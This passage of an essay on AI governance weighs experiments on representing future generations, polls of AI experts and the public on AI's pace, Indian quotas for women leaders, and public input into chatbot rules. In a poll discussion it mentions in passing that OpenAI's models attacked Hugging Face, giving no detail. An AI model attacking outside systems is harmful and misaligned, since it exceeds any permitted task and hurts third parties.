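*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan. Groups of three had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to share the one they chose. The first group in each sequence could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged. If five successive groups all took the larger sum, they would receive 9,000 yen in total, and the fifth group would get nothing. If all five took the smaller sum, they would receive 13,500 yen.

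In seven of the 12 lines, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that came later. That student's pay still depended on what the present group took. The smaller, sustainable sum was chosen by 21 of the 35 groups with a representative (60 per cent), compared with 7 of the 25 groups without one (28 per cent).

The representatives also seem to have persuaded people. In the end, 54 per cent of the other members of their groups favoured the sustainable choice, compared with 28 per cent of students in groups without a representative. However, 10 of the 33 representatives whose final opinions were clear preferred the larger sum themselves.

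The researchers also used a questionnaire to identify "prosocial" students, who cared about other people's results as well as their own. When all three members of a group were prosocial, 8 of 14 groups with a representative and 7 of 16 without one chose sustainably, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the other groups, 13 of 21 with a representative chose sustainably, compared with none of the nine without one. This suggests that appointing a representative can make up for not having picked the most generous people. But nine groups is a very small sample, and the students answered the questionnaire after making their choice, which may have affected their answers.

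The main result is also less certain than a sample of 60 groups suggests, because the groups did not decide independently. Each could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its line had chosen. Between zero and three of the five groups in each line without representatives chose sustainably, compared with two to five in each line with them. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want, and that they could see the later groups in the waiting room, whereas nobody making decisions today can meet the people of 2100.

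Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, tried the method on real plans in 2015. *The Challenges Ahead for “Future Design” Studies* (Kobayashi, 2018) describes four groups of five or six residents who drafted a vision of the town in 2060. Two groups spoke as themselves and two as people living in 2060. Hardy's *What Happens When a Town Governs From the Future?* reports that the organisers told the future groups to imagine travelling 40 years ahead and living there at their present age.

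One of the residents, Mikiko, was sceptical at first. According to *Appendix A. The Story of Mikiko in Yahaba Town*, the present-day groups insisted on free medical care and education for children growing up now, and she came to think they were obsessed with immediate problems. She did not blame them, because she would have done the same in their place.

The four groups then negotiated a joint plan that included more than half of the measures the future groups had proposed, according to RIETI's *Significance of emerging practices adopting “Imaginary Future Generations” (Ministry of the Future)*, an article in favour of the method. The town hall opened a Future Strategy Office in 2019. The joint plan shows that residents found the future groups' ideas acceptable, but not that they would have rejected or overlooked those ideas otherwise. It will be decades before anyone knows whether the plan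 was good for the people of 2060.

Water charges are a harder test, because residents have to pay them. Yoshioka (2019), in *Future Design Applied in the Town of Yahaba in Iwate Prefecture*, found that residents wanted both lower rates and safe, good-tasting water. Osaka University's *Adopting the perspective of Imaginary Future Generations (IFGs) will change the public* (2025) reports that in a later survey elsewhere in Japan, taking the viewpoint of a future generation significantly changed people's opinions about raising water rates.

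### Where role-taking has failed

Researchers have had mixed results outside Japan. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in Taiwan and asked half of them to imagine the lives of a future generation and answer in its place. Doing so made them 11 per cent more likely to choose a carbon tax, though they were only answering a questionnaire and did not have to pay the tax.

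Kuo and colleagues also review earlier studies. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) describes an experiment in which people played the money game alone. Players who first made a request as the next generation, then chose as the present one, were 15.8 per cent more likely to choose sustainably than players who made no such request. *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2017) describes a field experiment in Bangladesh, where representatives of the future changed choices in the countryside but had little effect in the city. In another study, role-taking did not make people more willing to give to environmental organisations.

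Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested a weaker intervention on 1,654 American parents. Some read a factual climate report, and others read an AI-written letter that claimed to come from either a person in the future or their own future child. Both kinds of letter increased parents' concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity. Reading a letter is different from having to argue a case aloud to two other people, so this does not refute Kamijo and colleagues. It does show that such an exercise could make a board more concerned about future generations without changing how it votes.

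Which future people a representative imagines also matters. In two experiments with more than 3,000 participants, *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* found that people chose more sustainably when they thought later members of their own group would benefit, and more selfishly when the benefits would go to outsiders, including when the groups were Japanese and Chinese. An American director told to speak for "the future" might picture future Americans, although people born in Bangladesh will live with the same superintelligence.

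### A vote that protected later groups

Later groups can also do well when they have no representative. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) gave groups of five people a shared pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance that another group would follow.

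When people chose individually, 68 per cent took their fair share of ten units or fewer. But of the 18 pools that went on to a second group, only 4 were still full, and none lasted to a fourth group. In a second version, each person voted on how much everyone should take, and the median of the five votes applied to everyone. All 20 pools survived until their games ended.

Arithmetic explains most of the difference. If four people take ten units each and the fifth takes more, the pool is gone. When 68 per cent of people are content to take ten, all five members of a random group will do so only about 15 per cent of the time (0.68⁵). But at least three of the five will do so 81 per cent of the time, and three are enough under the voting rule. Voting also reassured people who would hold back only if others did, and the share who chose ten or fewer rose to 88 per cent. At that level, at least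 three of the five will choose ten or fewer nearly 99 per cent of the time.

The rule stopped working when Hauser and colleagues let two of the five group members ignore the vote and take what they liked. In simulations based on people's actual choices, only 1.5 per cent of pools survived 15 generations, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound everyone. Hauser and colleagues compare this to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that bound only some countries. An American law on superintelligence would have the same gap if developers elsewhere could carry on developing it.

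Later groups had no say in any of these votes, but the present voters protected their interests anyway. Most people in the experiment already cared enough about later groups, and needed only a rule that kept a minority from taking too much. But the players knew exactly how much they could safely take. Nobody knows how fast developers can safely build AI, so a majority that wanted to protect the future could still vote for a dangerous launch by mistake.

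### Who could dismiss a guardian of the future?

People born in 2150 cannot choose or remove a person who claims to speak for them now, the way voters can with a legislator or clients can with a lawyer. Living politicians chose Shoham and Fülöp, then closed Shoham's office and demoted Fülöp, so a guardian has good reason to please people alive today. The Knesset member who resented moral instruction from an outsider had a point, because voters had elected him but not the commissioner.

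A guardian may also be wrong about what later people will want. A guardian in 1890 might have fought to save grazing land, expecting people in 1990 to still rely on horses. People in 2200 might be glad to share the world with digital minds, or appalled that anyone had allowed it. The representatives in the Kochi experiment didn't face this difficulty, because they knew that later students would want more money.

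Defenders of such offices can reply that some basic interests are easy to know. People in 2200 will need food and clean water. They will not want to be killed or to live under a ruler no one can ever remove. Uncertainty about their other wishes is a reason to leave them able to choose for themselves. A guardian could stick to these points and stay out of arguments about taste or religion, much as a newborn's guardian knows the baby needs feeding without knowing what career it will want.

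The lack of authorization is harder to answer, but charities have a similar problem. Their trustees serve people who did not appoint them, and a public official can step in if the trustees neglect their duty, as California's attorney general can with the OpenAI Foundation. A court could supervise a guardian of future generations in the same way, with the power to dismiss the guardian for neglecting the job but not for displeasing parliament. Judges alive today would still decide what counts as neglect.

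Even a perfectly honest guardian for people not yet born would be of limited help in deciding when to launch a superintelligence. Unlike people alive now, they would have almost nothing to lose by waiting, so a guardian whose only job was to protect them should nearly always ask for more time. This assumes that their interests count at all, which the person-affecting view denies.

That is a good reason to let a guardian argue but not decide. A government could borrow the Welsh rule and require an AI company to publish its answer to the guardian's objections before a launch. A company could try role-taking sooner, by having one director argue the case as someone living in 2100. Organo, a Japanese water engineering company, has used Future Design to plan its research. In a questionnaire that RIETI describes, employees who took the viewpoint of people in the future cared less about costs and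 about being different from competitors. AI executives often give competition as their reason for not slowing down, so role-taking would be worth testing with them on a real launch decision.

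## How far the people who decide differ from the public

Guardians and role-taking exercises are meant to bring missing viewpoints into decisions. The more today's decision-makers differ from everyone else in who they are and what they think, the more viewpoints are missing.

### Who they are

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg run five of the six companies that signed September's White House accord. All five are male billionaires who live in the United States, and they range in age from 41 to 63. Huang comes from Taiwan and Musk from South Africa. Amodei has a doctorate in physics, while Altman and Zuckerberg left university without degrees. Half the people their decisions affect are women or girls, half are younger than about 31, and 96 per cent live outside the United States.

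AI researchers are a much larger group, and its make-up is uncertain. In late 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 conferences. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) explain in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that no definitive figures exist for this population, so Pew could not adjust its sample to match it. Too few Black or Hispanic experts replied for Pew to report their answers separately, and Pew says this reflects the make-up of the field.

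About a quarter of the experts who replied seem to have been women. Pew found that 63 per cent of the male experts and 36 per cent of the female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. The figure for the whole group was 56 per cent, which would be the average if there were roughly three men for every woman.

Most of these experts have no say over frontier systems. Someone who presents a paper on reading X-rays has no more power over OpenAI's next model than a member of the public does. Pew's survey shows what people with technical knowledge think, which may differ from what the few people in charge think.

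### Experts and the public

Pew also surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, using a random sample of home addresses. Both groups answered many of the same questions.

| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
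| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strong | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The groups disagree mostly about how AI will turn out. They are only a few points apart on regulation and corporate responsibility, so the experts' optimism does not seem to make them want fewer rules.

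The experts are less optimistic than the public on some questions. For example, they were nearly twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, agrees with them. He can picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Recruiting more women would probably narrow the gap only a little. If half of Pew's experts had been women, with the same opinions as the women who replied, about 50 per cent of them all would have expected a positive effect, still nearly three times the public's 17 per cent.

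Pew asked separately how well the people who design AI take different groups' views into account. Among the experts, 75 per cent thought designers did this at least somewhat well for men, and 44 per cent thought so for women. This is different from asking who is on the design teams, because a team of men could listen carefully to women, and a team with many women could still build whatever its investors wanted.

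### Speed and trust in 2026

Pew's answers are two years old, and newer polls have asked Americans directly about how fast AI is being developed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by the AP-NORC Center. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) covers a Quinnipiac University poll from the same week, and *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a poll of registered voters that Fox News ran the previous December.

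| Poll | Sample | Choice | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Slow or stop AI to understand the safety risks better | Nearly 80% in favour |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ending 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Slowing AI down would be a good or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
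| Reuters/Ipsos, same poll | 1,277 adults | More important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the world | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% careful, 20% rapid |

About a third of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or gave no answer, which makes support for slowing down look much lower than in Quinnipiac's poll. Of those who chose a side, 81 per cent (55 out of 68) thought slowing down would be good, which is close to Quinnipiac's figure. But Quinnipiac's figure combines people who would slow AI with people who would stop it. The distinction matters because CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

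Results shift like this because few people have a settled opinion on how fast companies should develop AI. When a pollster asks, they work out an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. If the question mentions safety risks, people think of accidents, but the same people might answer differently if it mentioned cancer. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69 per cent agreed that staying ahead of China was important. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose between leading the world and developing AI safely, only 23 per cent chose leading.

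Recent news can also affect answers. The September polls came after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and 69 per cent of the Reuters/Ipsos sample had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. But opinion has not shifted with every major story. In April 2025, 44 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI did more harm than good in daily life. That share rose to 55 per cent in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, and was 53 per cent in September, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

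The unelected executives are closer than the elected president to public opinion on how fast AI should develop. Amodei and Altman both called for a slower pace in September, while Trump dismissed calls for more regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Yet 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents did not trust the leaders of AI companies. People can agree with an executive's call to slow down and still doubt that he will do it, or think the decision should not be his.

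Americans are much less sure who should have the power instead. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Balara reports little agreement among voters about who should regulate AI.

Scientists ranked above politicians and companies when the Future of Life Institute (2025), the group behind the Statement on Superintelligence, asked American adults who should determine the development of AI that matches experts or surpasses all humans. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and technology companies came fourth. Just under two thirds also supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. The institute campaigns for a halt, so it has an interest in that result, and the wording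 about proving safety makes a pause sound reasonable. The ranking is less obviously open to that bias, and it is consistent with the distrust in the other polls.

### Outside the United States

A chief executive whose views matched American opinion perfectly might still disagree with most of the people his decisions affect. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or technology companies, and was either national or international. They varied these features to estimate how much each one influenced people's choices.

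Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. Their preferences for government over companies, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter as strong. The results varied considerably between countries.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
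| UK | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| US | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |

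Each country supplied about 2,000 people regardless of its size, so the 12-point average doesn't estimate world opinion. India has about 20 times as many people as Britain, so each Indian respondent represents about 20 times as many people as each British one. China and India have nearly four fifths of the seven countries' combined population, and their respondents had the weakest preference for safety. Weighting by population would therefore make the overall preference for safety smaller.

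The results also complicate the usual complaint about American companies, because people in Brazil were slightly more willing to let technology firms regulate themselves than to rely on government. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private bodies where the state is poorly equipped to govern complex technology. Brazilians who prefer self-regulation may still want a say in what the companies do.

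All respondents answered questions about AI at work, in policing and in war, but not about superintelligence. Someone who wants companies to regulate workplace software might feel very differently about them regulating a system that could kill everyone.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elites with other people, defining elites as those with a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job. Elites had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other people did, but a stronger preference for government control over company control. AI executives have high incomes and managerial jobs, though Altman and Zuckerberg did not complete university degrees. If executives share this group's typical opinions, they are likely to underestimate how much other people care about safety.

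### Do older people want AI sooner?

If people followed narrow self-interest, the old should want superintelligence sooner than the young do. The AP-NORC poll slightly supports this prediction. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of adults under 30 were worried about the pace, compared with 60 per cent of those aged 60 and over. Pointer describes the worried respondents as people who think AI should be slowed, but the poll asked whether it was developing too fast, and someone can think so without wanting the government to interfere.

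The age gap may be much smaller than it looks. About a fifth of American adults are under 30 and nearly a third are 60 or over. If the sample had similar proportions, the margin of error on the ten-point difference would be about eight points, so the true difference could be as little as two points.

The prediction fails more clearly on what most older people want. In the ten-year example, launching immediately is better for nearly everyone over 60. Anyone who reasoned that way would call AI development too slow, but most people of that age called it too fast. Only 8 per cent of all adults called it too slow.

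Other surveys show no consistent pattern by age. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, 80 per cent were concerned about AI, and Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) reports that concern was similar at all ages. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI rose with age. Regulation does not necessarily slow a launch, but people desperate for a cure seem unlikely to be the strongest supporters of more rules.

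Young people's worries may have more to do with work than with how many years they have left. In the March poll, 81 per cent of Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2008, by The Decoder's definition) expected AI to reduce job opportunities, the highest share of any age group. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI that year, especially young adults, who had grown more sceptical about its effect on jobs and its overall impact. A 25-year-old looking for a first job has a good reason to want AI to develop more slowly, even if she never thinks about her life expectancy.

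An older person can also be relaxed about the pace of AI without hoping for a longer life. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in New Mexico, told the Associated Press that the pace did not really bother her, because technology speeds up once it gets going. She worried instead that AI might make people lazy and weaken personal connections.

A better test would ask people of different ages whether they expected AI to extend their own lives, and then how soon they wanted it to arrive. If Bostrom's reasoning influences people, older people should want AI sooner mainly when they expect to benefit. His reasoning would have little effect on people who regard a cure for ageing as science fiction.

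### What AI researchers say about risk and speed

Some of the people building AI are at least as worried as the public, including Pachocki at OpenAI and Hubinger at Anthropic, who estimates a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction. July's letter about slowing development drew 1,224 signatures from employees.

The signatures show that more than a few people share this concern, but not how common it is among researchers, because staff who disagreed had no reason to sign and some who agreed may have feared for their careers. Pew found that 39 per cent of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60 per cent of experts at universities.

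Researchers and the public also differ on how soon governments should regulate AI that might have experiences of its own, such as pain. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed both groups, the public's average support for passing regulation now was 0.81 on a scale from −2 to 2, while the researchers' was −0.09, close to neutral. Both groups rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, with averages of −0.99 for the public and −1.17 for the researchers, so their main difference was over timing.

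### The charge against the study of extinction

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that researchers' existing methods for studying catastrophes that could destroy humanity were unfit for purpose and might even increase the danger. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

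In a 2024 version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp say a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It combines utilitarianism, longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future) and transhumanism (the hope that technology will take people beyond their biological limits). Under this approach, an existential catastrophe is the loss of a vast amount of value, with or without extinction. A future in which ten billion people lived contentedly on Earth for a million years but never settled space could therefore count as an existential catastrophe, even though many of those people would not see it that way.

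Cremer and Kemp argue that most people don't hold these values, although the field often speaks for humanity as a whole. They call this undemocratic and say the approach suits the interests of elites who are themselves adding to the risk.

A few rich donors also supplied much of the money. Cremer and Kemp found that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up with Cari Tuna, had given the Future of Humanity Institute over $14 million. Musk had also funded the institute. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential.

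Cremer described her work on the paper in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their time and money. She said that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over the paper, including over whether funders might turn against them. Her account doesn't prove that any donor threatened them, but fear of losing a grant can be enough to keep a junior researcher quiet.

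Defenders of the field reply that many kinds of work attract people with unusual values. Animal charities, for example, employ more vegetarians than banks do, and they aren't expected to hire a representative sample of the public. Defenders add that longtermists are common in extinction research but rare almost everywhere else, so other moral views still get plenty of attention. Critics answer that extinction differs from other causes because everyone's survival is at stake, including that of people who reject the field's priorities.

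Some defenders also doubt that votes could direct research money well, since a neglected danger is by definition one that most people have overlooked. That is a good reason to let donors fund unpopular research, but a weaker one for letting them set public policy. If a government enforced the AI Futures Project's illustrative limit of 1 per cent existential risk a month, someone would have to define existential risk, and citizens could reasonably object to a definition that counted humanity staying on Earth as a disaster.

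By 2026 most of the public shared the field's main fear. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent of adults were concerned that future AI could pose an existential threat to humanity. This weakens any suggestion that only an odd minority worries about extinction, but it isn't evidence against Cremer and Kemp's point about values, because a person can fear dying in a catastrophe without caring how many people might live in other galaxies.

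### Knowledge, interests or values

Experts might be more optimistic than the public because they know more about AI, because they expect to gain more from it, or because they care about different things. If knowledge explains the gap, people should move towards the experts' view as they learn more. If personal gain explains it, other people have reason to discount the experts' optimism. If values explain it, the gap would remain no matter how much everyone learned or how fairly companies shared the profits.

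Knowledge probably explains some of the gap. Experts have seen what the systems can do, and they may have been right to expect trouble for truck drivers before most of the public did. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, so knowledge does not seem to make people want companies left alone. Researchers could test the effect of knowledge by giving a random half of the public good information about AI and then comparing the two halves' opinions. They could also check experts' and the public's predictions about jobs against what happens.

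Interests probably matter too. Three quarters of Pew's experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that Americans with lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat, while those with higher incomes tended to see it as a benefit. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the 21-point gap in confidence in companies between university and company experts, because both groups work on AI.

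Salary is not the only possible reason for that gap, since people who already distrust companies may choose to work at universities. Following the same researchers as they changed jobs would help separate the two explanations. If a researcher's confidence in companies rose after she joined one, her interests would be a plausible cause, although she might also have learned something reassuring there. Pollsters could avoid this problem by asking a random half of a public sample to suppose that every household would receive an equal share of AI profits, then checking whether that half wanted faster development than the other half.

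Values are harder to isolate, because most poll questions mix them with predictions. Someone who says AI is developing too fast may expect an accident, or may think an accident is unlikely but that nobody should take the chance. A survey could give experts and the public the same facts and ask them to choose, for example, between launching now with a 20 per cent risk of extinction and launching in ten years with a 15 per cent risk, with the same benefits for everyone if the launch succeeded. If the groups still chose differently, a difference in values would be the most likely explanation.

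Even then, some people would not accept the facts in the question. An engineer who thinks the real risk is one in a thousand may answer with that figure in mind, even if the question gives a different one. The surveyors could ask people afterwards what risk they had assumed. They would also need to try several wordings of the question.

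## Whether changing who is asked changes what is chosen

Experts and the public can disagree in a survey and still make the same decisions once they are in charge. A woman who leads a village council has to stay within a budget and keep voters happy, just as a man does. A standard model of elections predicts that replacing him with her will not change the council's decisions, because candidates who want to win all promise what the voter in the middle wants.

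The best way to test that prediction is to change the leaders at random and see what they do. The studies of parents in office could not do this, because children aren't assigned at random. India came close to doing it with council leaders.

### Wells and roads in India

In the early 1990s, a constitutional amendment gave India's village councils more control over public money and required states to reserve a third of the leaders' posts for women. Each council serves about 10,000 people in several villages and looks after their wells, roads and public buildings. It decides by majority vote, and its leader has no veto but is the only member who works full time. Officials listed the councils by an old serial number and reserved the leader's post in every third one. Whether a post was reserved therefore did not depend on how much the villages already cared about what women wanted. Most comparisons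 of this kind are unreliable because places that care more about what women want are also more likely to choose women as leaders.

*Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) covers 161 councils in Birbhum, a district of West Bengal, and 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a much poorer and drier district of Rajasthan. It records what the councils had built or repaired over about two years, and what men and women had formally asked for. The table shows each type of request as a share of all requests for public works.

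| | Women's requests | Men's requests | Post reserved for a woman | Post not reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water, West Bengal | 31% | 17% | 23.8 facilities per village | 14.7 |
| Drinking water, Rajasthan | 54% | 43% | 7.3 facilities per hamlet | 4.7 |
| Roads, West Bengal | 31% | 25% | 41% of villages had good roads | 23% |
| Roads, Rajasthan | 13% | 23% | 90% of hamlets had good roads | 98% |
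| Irrigation, West Bengal | 4% | 20% | 3.0 facilities per village | 3.4 |

Reserving the post increased the number of new or repaired drinking-water facilities by 62 per cent in West Bengal and 56 per cent in Rajasthan. These estimates are imprecise. In West Bengal, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one to 17 extra facilities per village.

The results for roads are the most convincing, because roads were better under women leaders in West Bengal but worse under them in Rajasthan. In West Bengal women did most of the paid work on the roads, so they had a reason to want more of it. In Rajasthan men and women both did that work, but men also needed good roads to travel in search of jobs. If the women leaders had simply been more honest or hard-working than the men, roads should have improved in both states. Irrigation is an exception. Men in West Bengal asked for it far more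 often than women did, yet the two groups of councils built about the same amount.

The women were also poorer and less educated than the male leaders, and almost all were new to politics. In West Bengal, 43 per cent of the women in reserved posts said their husbands helped them, while 13 per cent of the other leaders had help from a spouse. Chattopadhyay and Duflo therefore compared the women with leaders who were also new to the post, with leaders whose posts were due to be reserved at the next election, and with men from equally poor, low-status groups. The differences in what councils built remained about the same each time.

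Women leaders spent more on what women across the district tended to want, apparently because, as women, they shared those priorities. They did not spend more on whatever the women of a particular village had complained about.

Later research casts doubt on how often this happens. *New Evidence on the Effects of Randomly Assigned Reservations for Women Leaders*, a preliminary draft by Green, Singh and Sood, examines 4,351 councils in Rajasthan, more than 40 times as many as the original study covered there. (Green and Sood also worked on the re-examination of American legislators with daughters.) The draft uses official records of a national programme that pays rural people to work on local projects, which council leaders propose and manage.

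Between 2011 and 2014, councils with no reservation in either of the previous two elections completed an average of about 52 of these projects. Reserving the post in 2010 changed that number by less than one. It also made almost no difference to water conservation projects, and the confidence interval rules out a change of more than about 10 per cent in either direction. Green and colleagues found no effect even when they compared councils where the post had been reserved for four terms in a row with councils where it had not been reserved in any of those terms. They also found no effect in Uttar Pradesh.

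The two studies measured somewhat different things, such as ponds that hold rainwater for crops in one and village hand pumps in the other. The jobs programme also requires councils to spend most of the money on wages, which limits what a leader can build. But Green and colleagues also review about a dozen other studies, and these disagree. In four southern states, researchers found that women cared more than men about drinking water, yet reserved councils provided no more of it. A study using a 2005 national survey found that women leaders were much more likely to act on what women wanted.

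*Does female reservation affect long-term political outcomes?* reports a different result, using 15 years of data from across India. Reservation lowered leaders' qualifications and often had a negative effect on public services, but women took more part in politics and people became better able to hold leaders to account. Those gains may make it worth giving women a say even if the council builds the same things as before.

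The 2004 study is still good evidence that changing the leader changed what two districts built around 2000, but the later work makes it unsafe to expect the same elsewhere. Husbands or powerful local men may control some women leaders, and in other places spending rules may leave any leader little choice. A new director of an AI company could face similar limits if investors and rivals had already determined most of what the company could do.

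### When the public wrote a chatbot's rules

The Indian women held an office with a budget, but members of the public who take part in decisions about AI usually just give an opinion, and a company decides what to do with it.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that organises public consultations on technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's staff had compiled Claude's existing principles, or constitution, from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. They proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by opinion, and the organisers looked for statements that both groups supported.

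The public's list and the company's overlapped by about half. The public put more weight on balanced, objective information and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Their list was also more likely than the company's to describe what the chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid.

Anthropic then trained one model on each list and compared the two models. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine characteristics, including age, race and disability. The two models expressed similar political opinions in their answers.

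Anthropic trained the models in the same way on different rules, so the rules very probably caused the difference in bias. But the exercise cannot show how much of the difference in the rules came from the people involved, because the method of producing the rules changed too. Anthropic's staff had compiled theirs from existing documents, while the public voted on one another's suggestions in Polis, a tool designed to find agreement. The organisers also merged similar statements and rewrote them in a form suitable for training. A thousand Anthropic employees using Polis might have produced much the same list as the public did, but nobody tested this.

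The lasting change to Anthropic's products was small. In 2024 the company said it had drawn on this exercise to add a principle encouraging respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The participants influenced that choice, but Anthropic decided which of their principles to keep.

In *Democratizing AI*, Naismith interviewed Divya Siddarth, who runs the Collective Intelligence Project. Siddarth doesn't think people on the street can say how to evaluate a new model. She would ask them about decisions that depend on values and leave technical specifications to engineers. This division is useful, but the biggest decisions involve both values and technical questions. An engineer may be better at estimating whether a launch carries a 5 or a 20 per cent risk, but deciding whether 5 per cent is acceptable depends on values.

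Siddarth also described a project with OpenAI in early 2023 that asked people which risks from AI worried them. She said the public debate at the time was about whether AI would save or destroy humanity, but ordinary people mostly worried about relying on it too much. Asking them seems to have changed which risks were discussed. Her organisation earns money from such exercises, so she has a reason to say they reveal something new. Quinnipiac's September poll, which found widespread fear of extinction, suggests that opinions may also have changed since then, though the pollsters asked about that danger directly.

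### Choosing the people who rate the answers

Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, so the choice of raters can affect how a model behaves. Suppose that 60 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women prefer model A to model B. If 80 of 100 raters are men, A wins by 55 votes to 45. If half are women, B wins by about 52 to 48. Model A wins whenever men make up more than 60 per cent of the raters. Changing the mix of raters can change the winner only if most men prefer one model and most women prefer the other. If 55 per cent of women preferred A instead of 35 per cent, A would win with any mix.

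In 2024 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published PRISM, a dataset that helps show how often this happens with real models. About 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 AI models, rated their answers, and completed a survey about their own background and views, which is linked to their ratings. The models' rankings varied with where participants were from, partly because participants chose their own topics, and a model that gives good advice on cooking may do badly on abortion.

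Kirk and colleagues then repeatedly drew small groups of raters from the data, found each group's favourite model, and checked how well that model suited everybody else. When a group left out some kinds of people, it was more likely to favour a model that served those people badly. This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of raters matters, because the models and ratings stayed the same and only the group of raters changed. However, the effect occurred only in calculations, and no company replaced a model because of it. The raters could also choose only among models that companies had already built.

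In August 2025, OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult requests and give their reasons. The rankings mostly matched the document, but some participants would, for example, have let the models write erotica for adults or political messages tailored to particular groups.

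OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these disagreements suggested. It postponed the change on erotica, saying it needed more research and product work, and rejected the one on political messages because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Caution about mass persuasion is reasonable, and a company shouldn't adopt a dangerous rule merely because a survey supports it, but the participants changed the rules only where OpenAI agreed with them.

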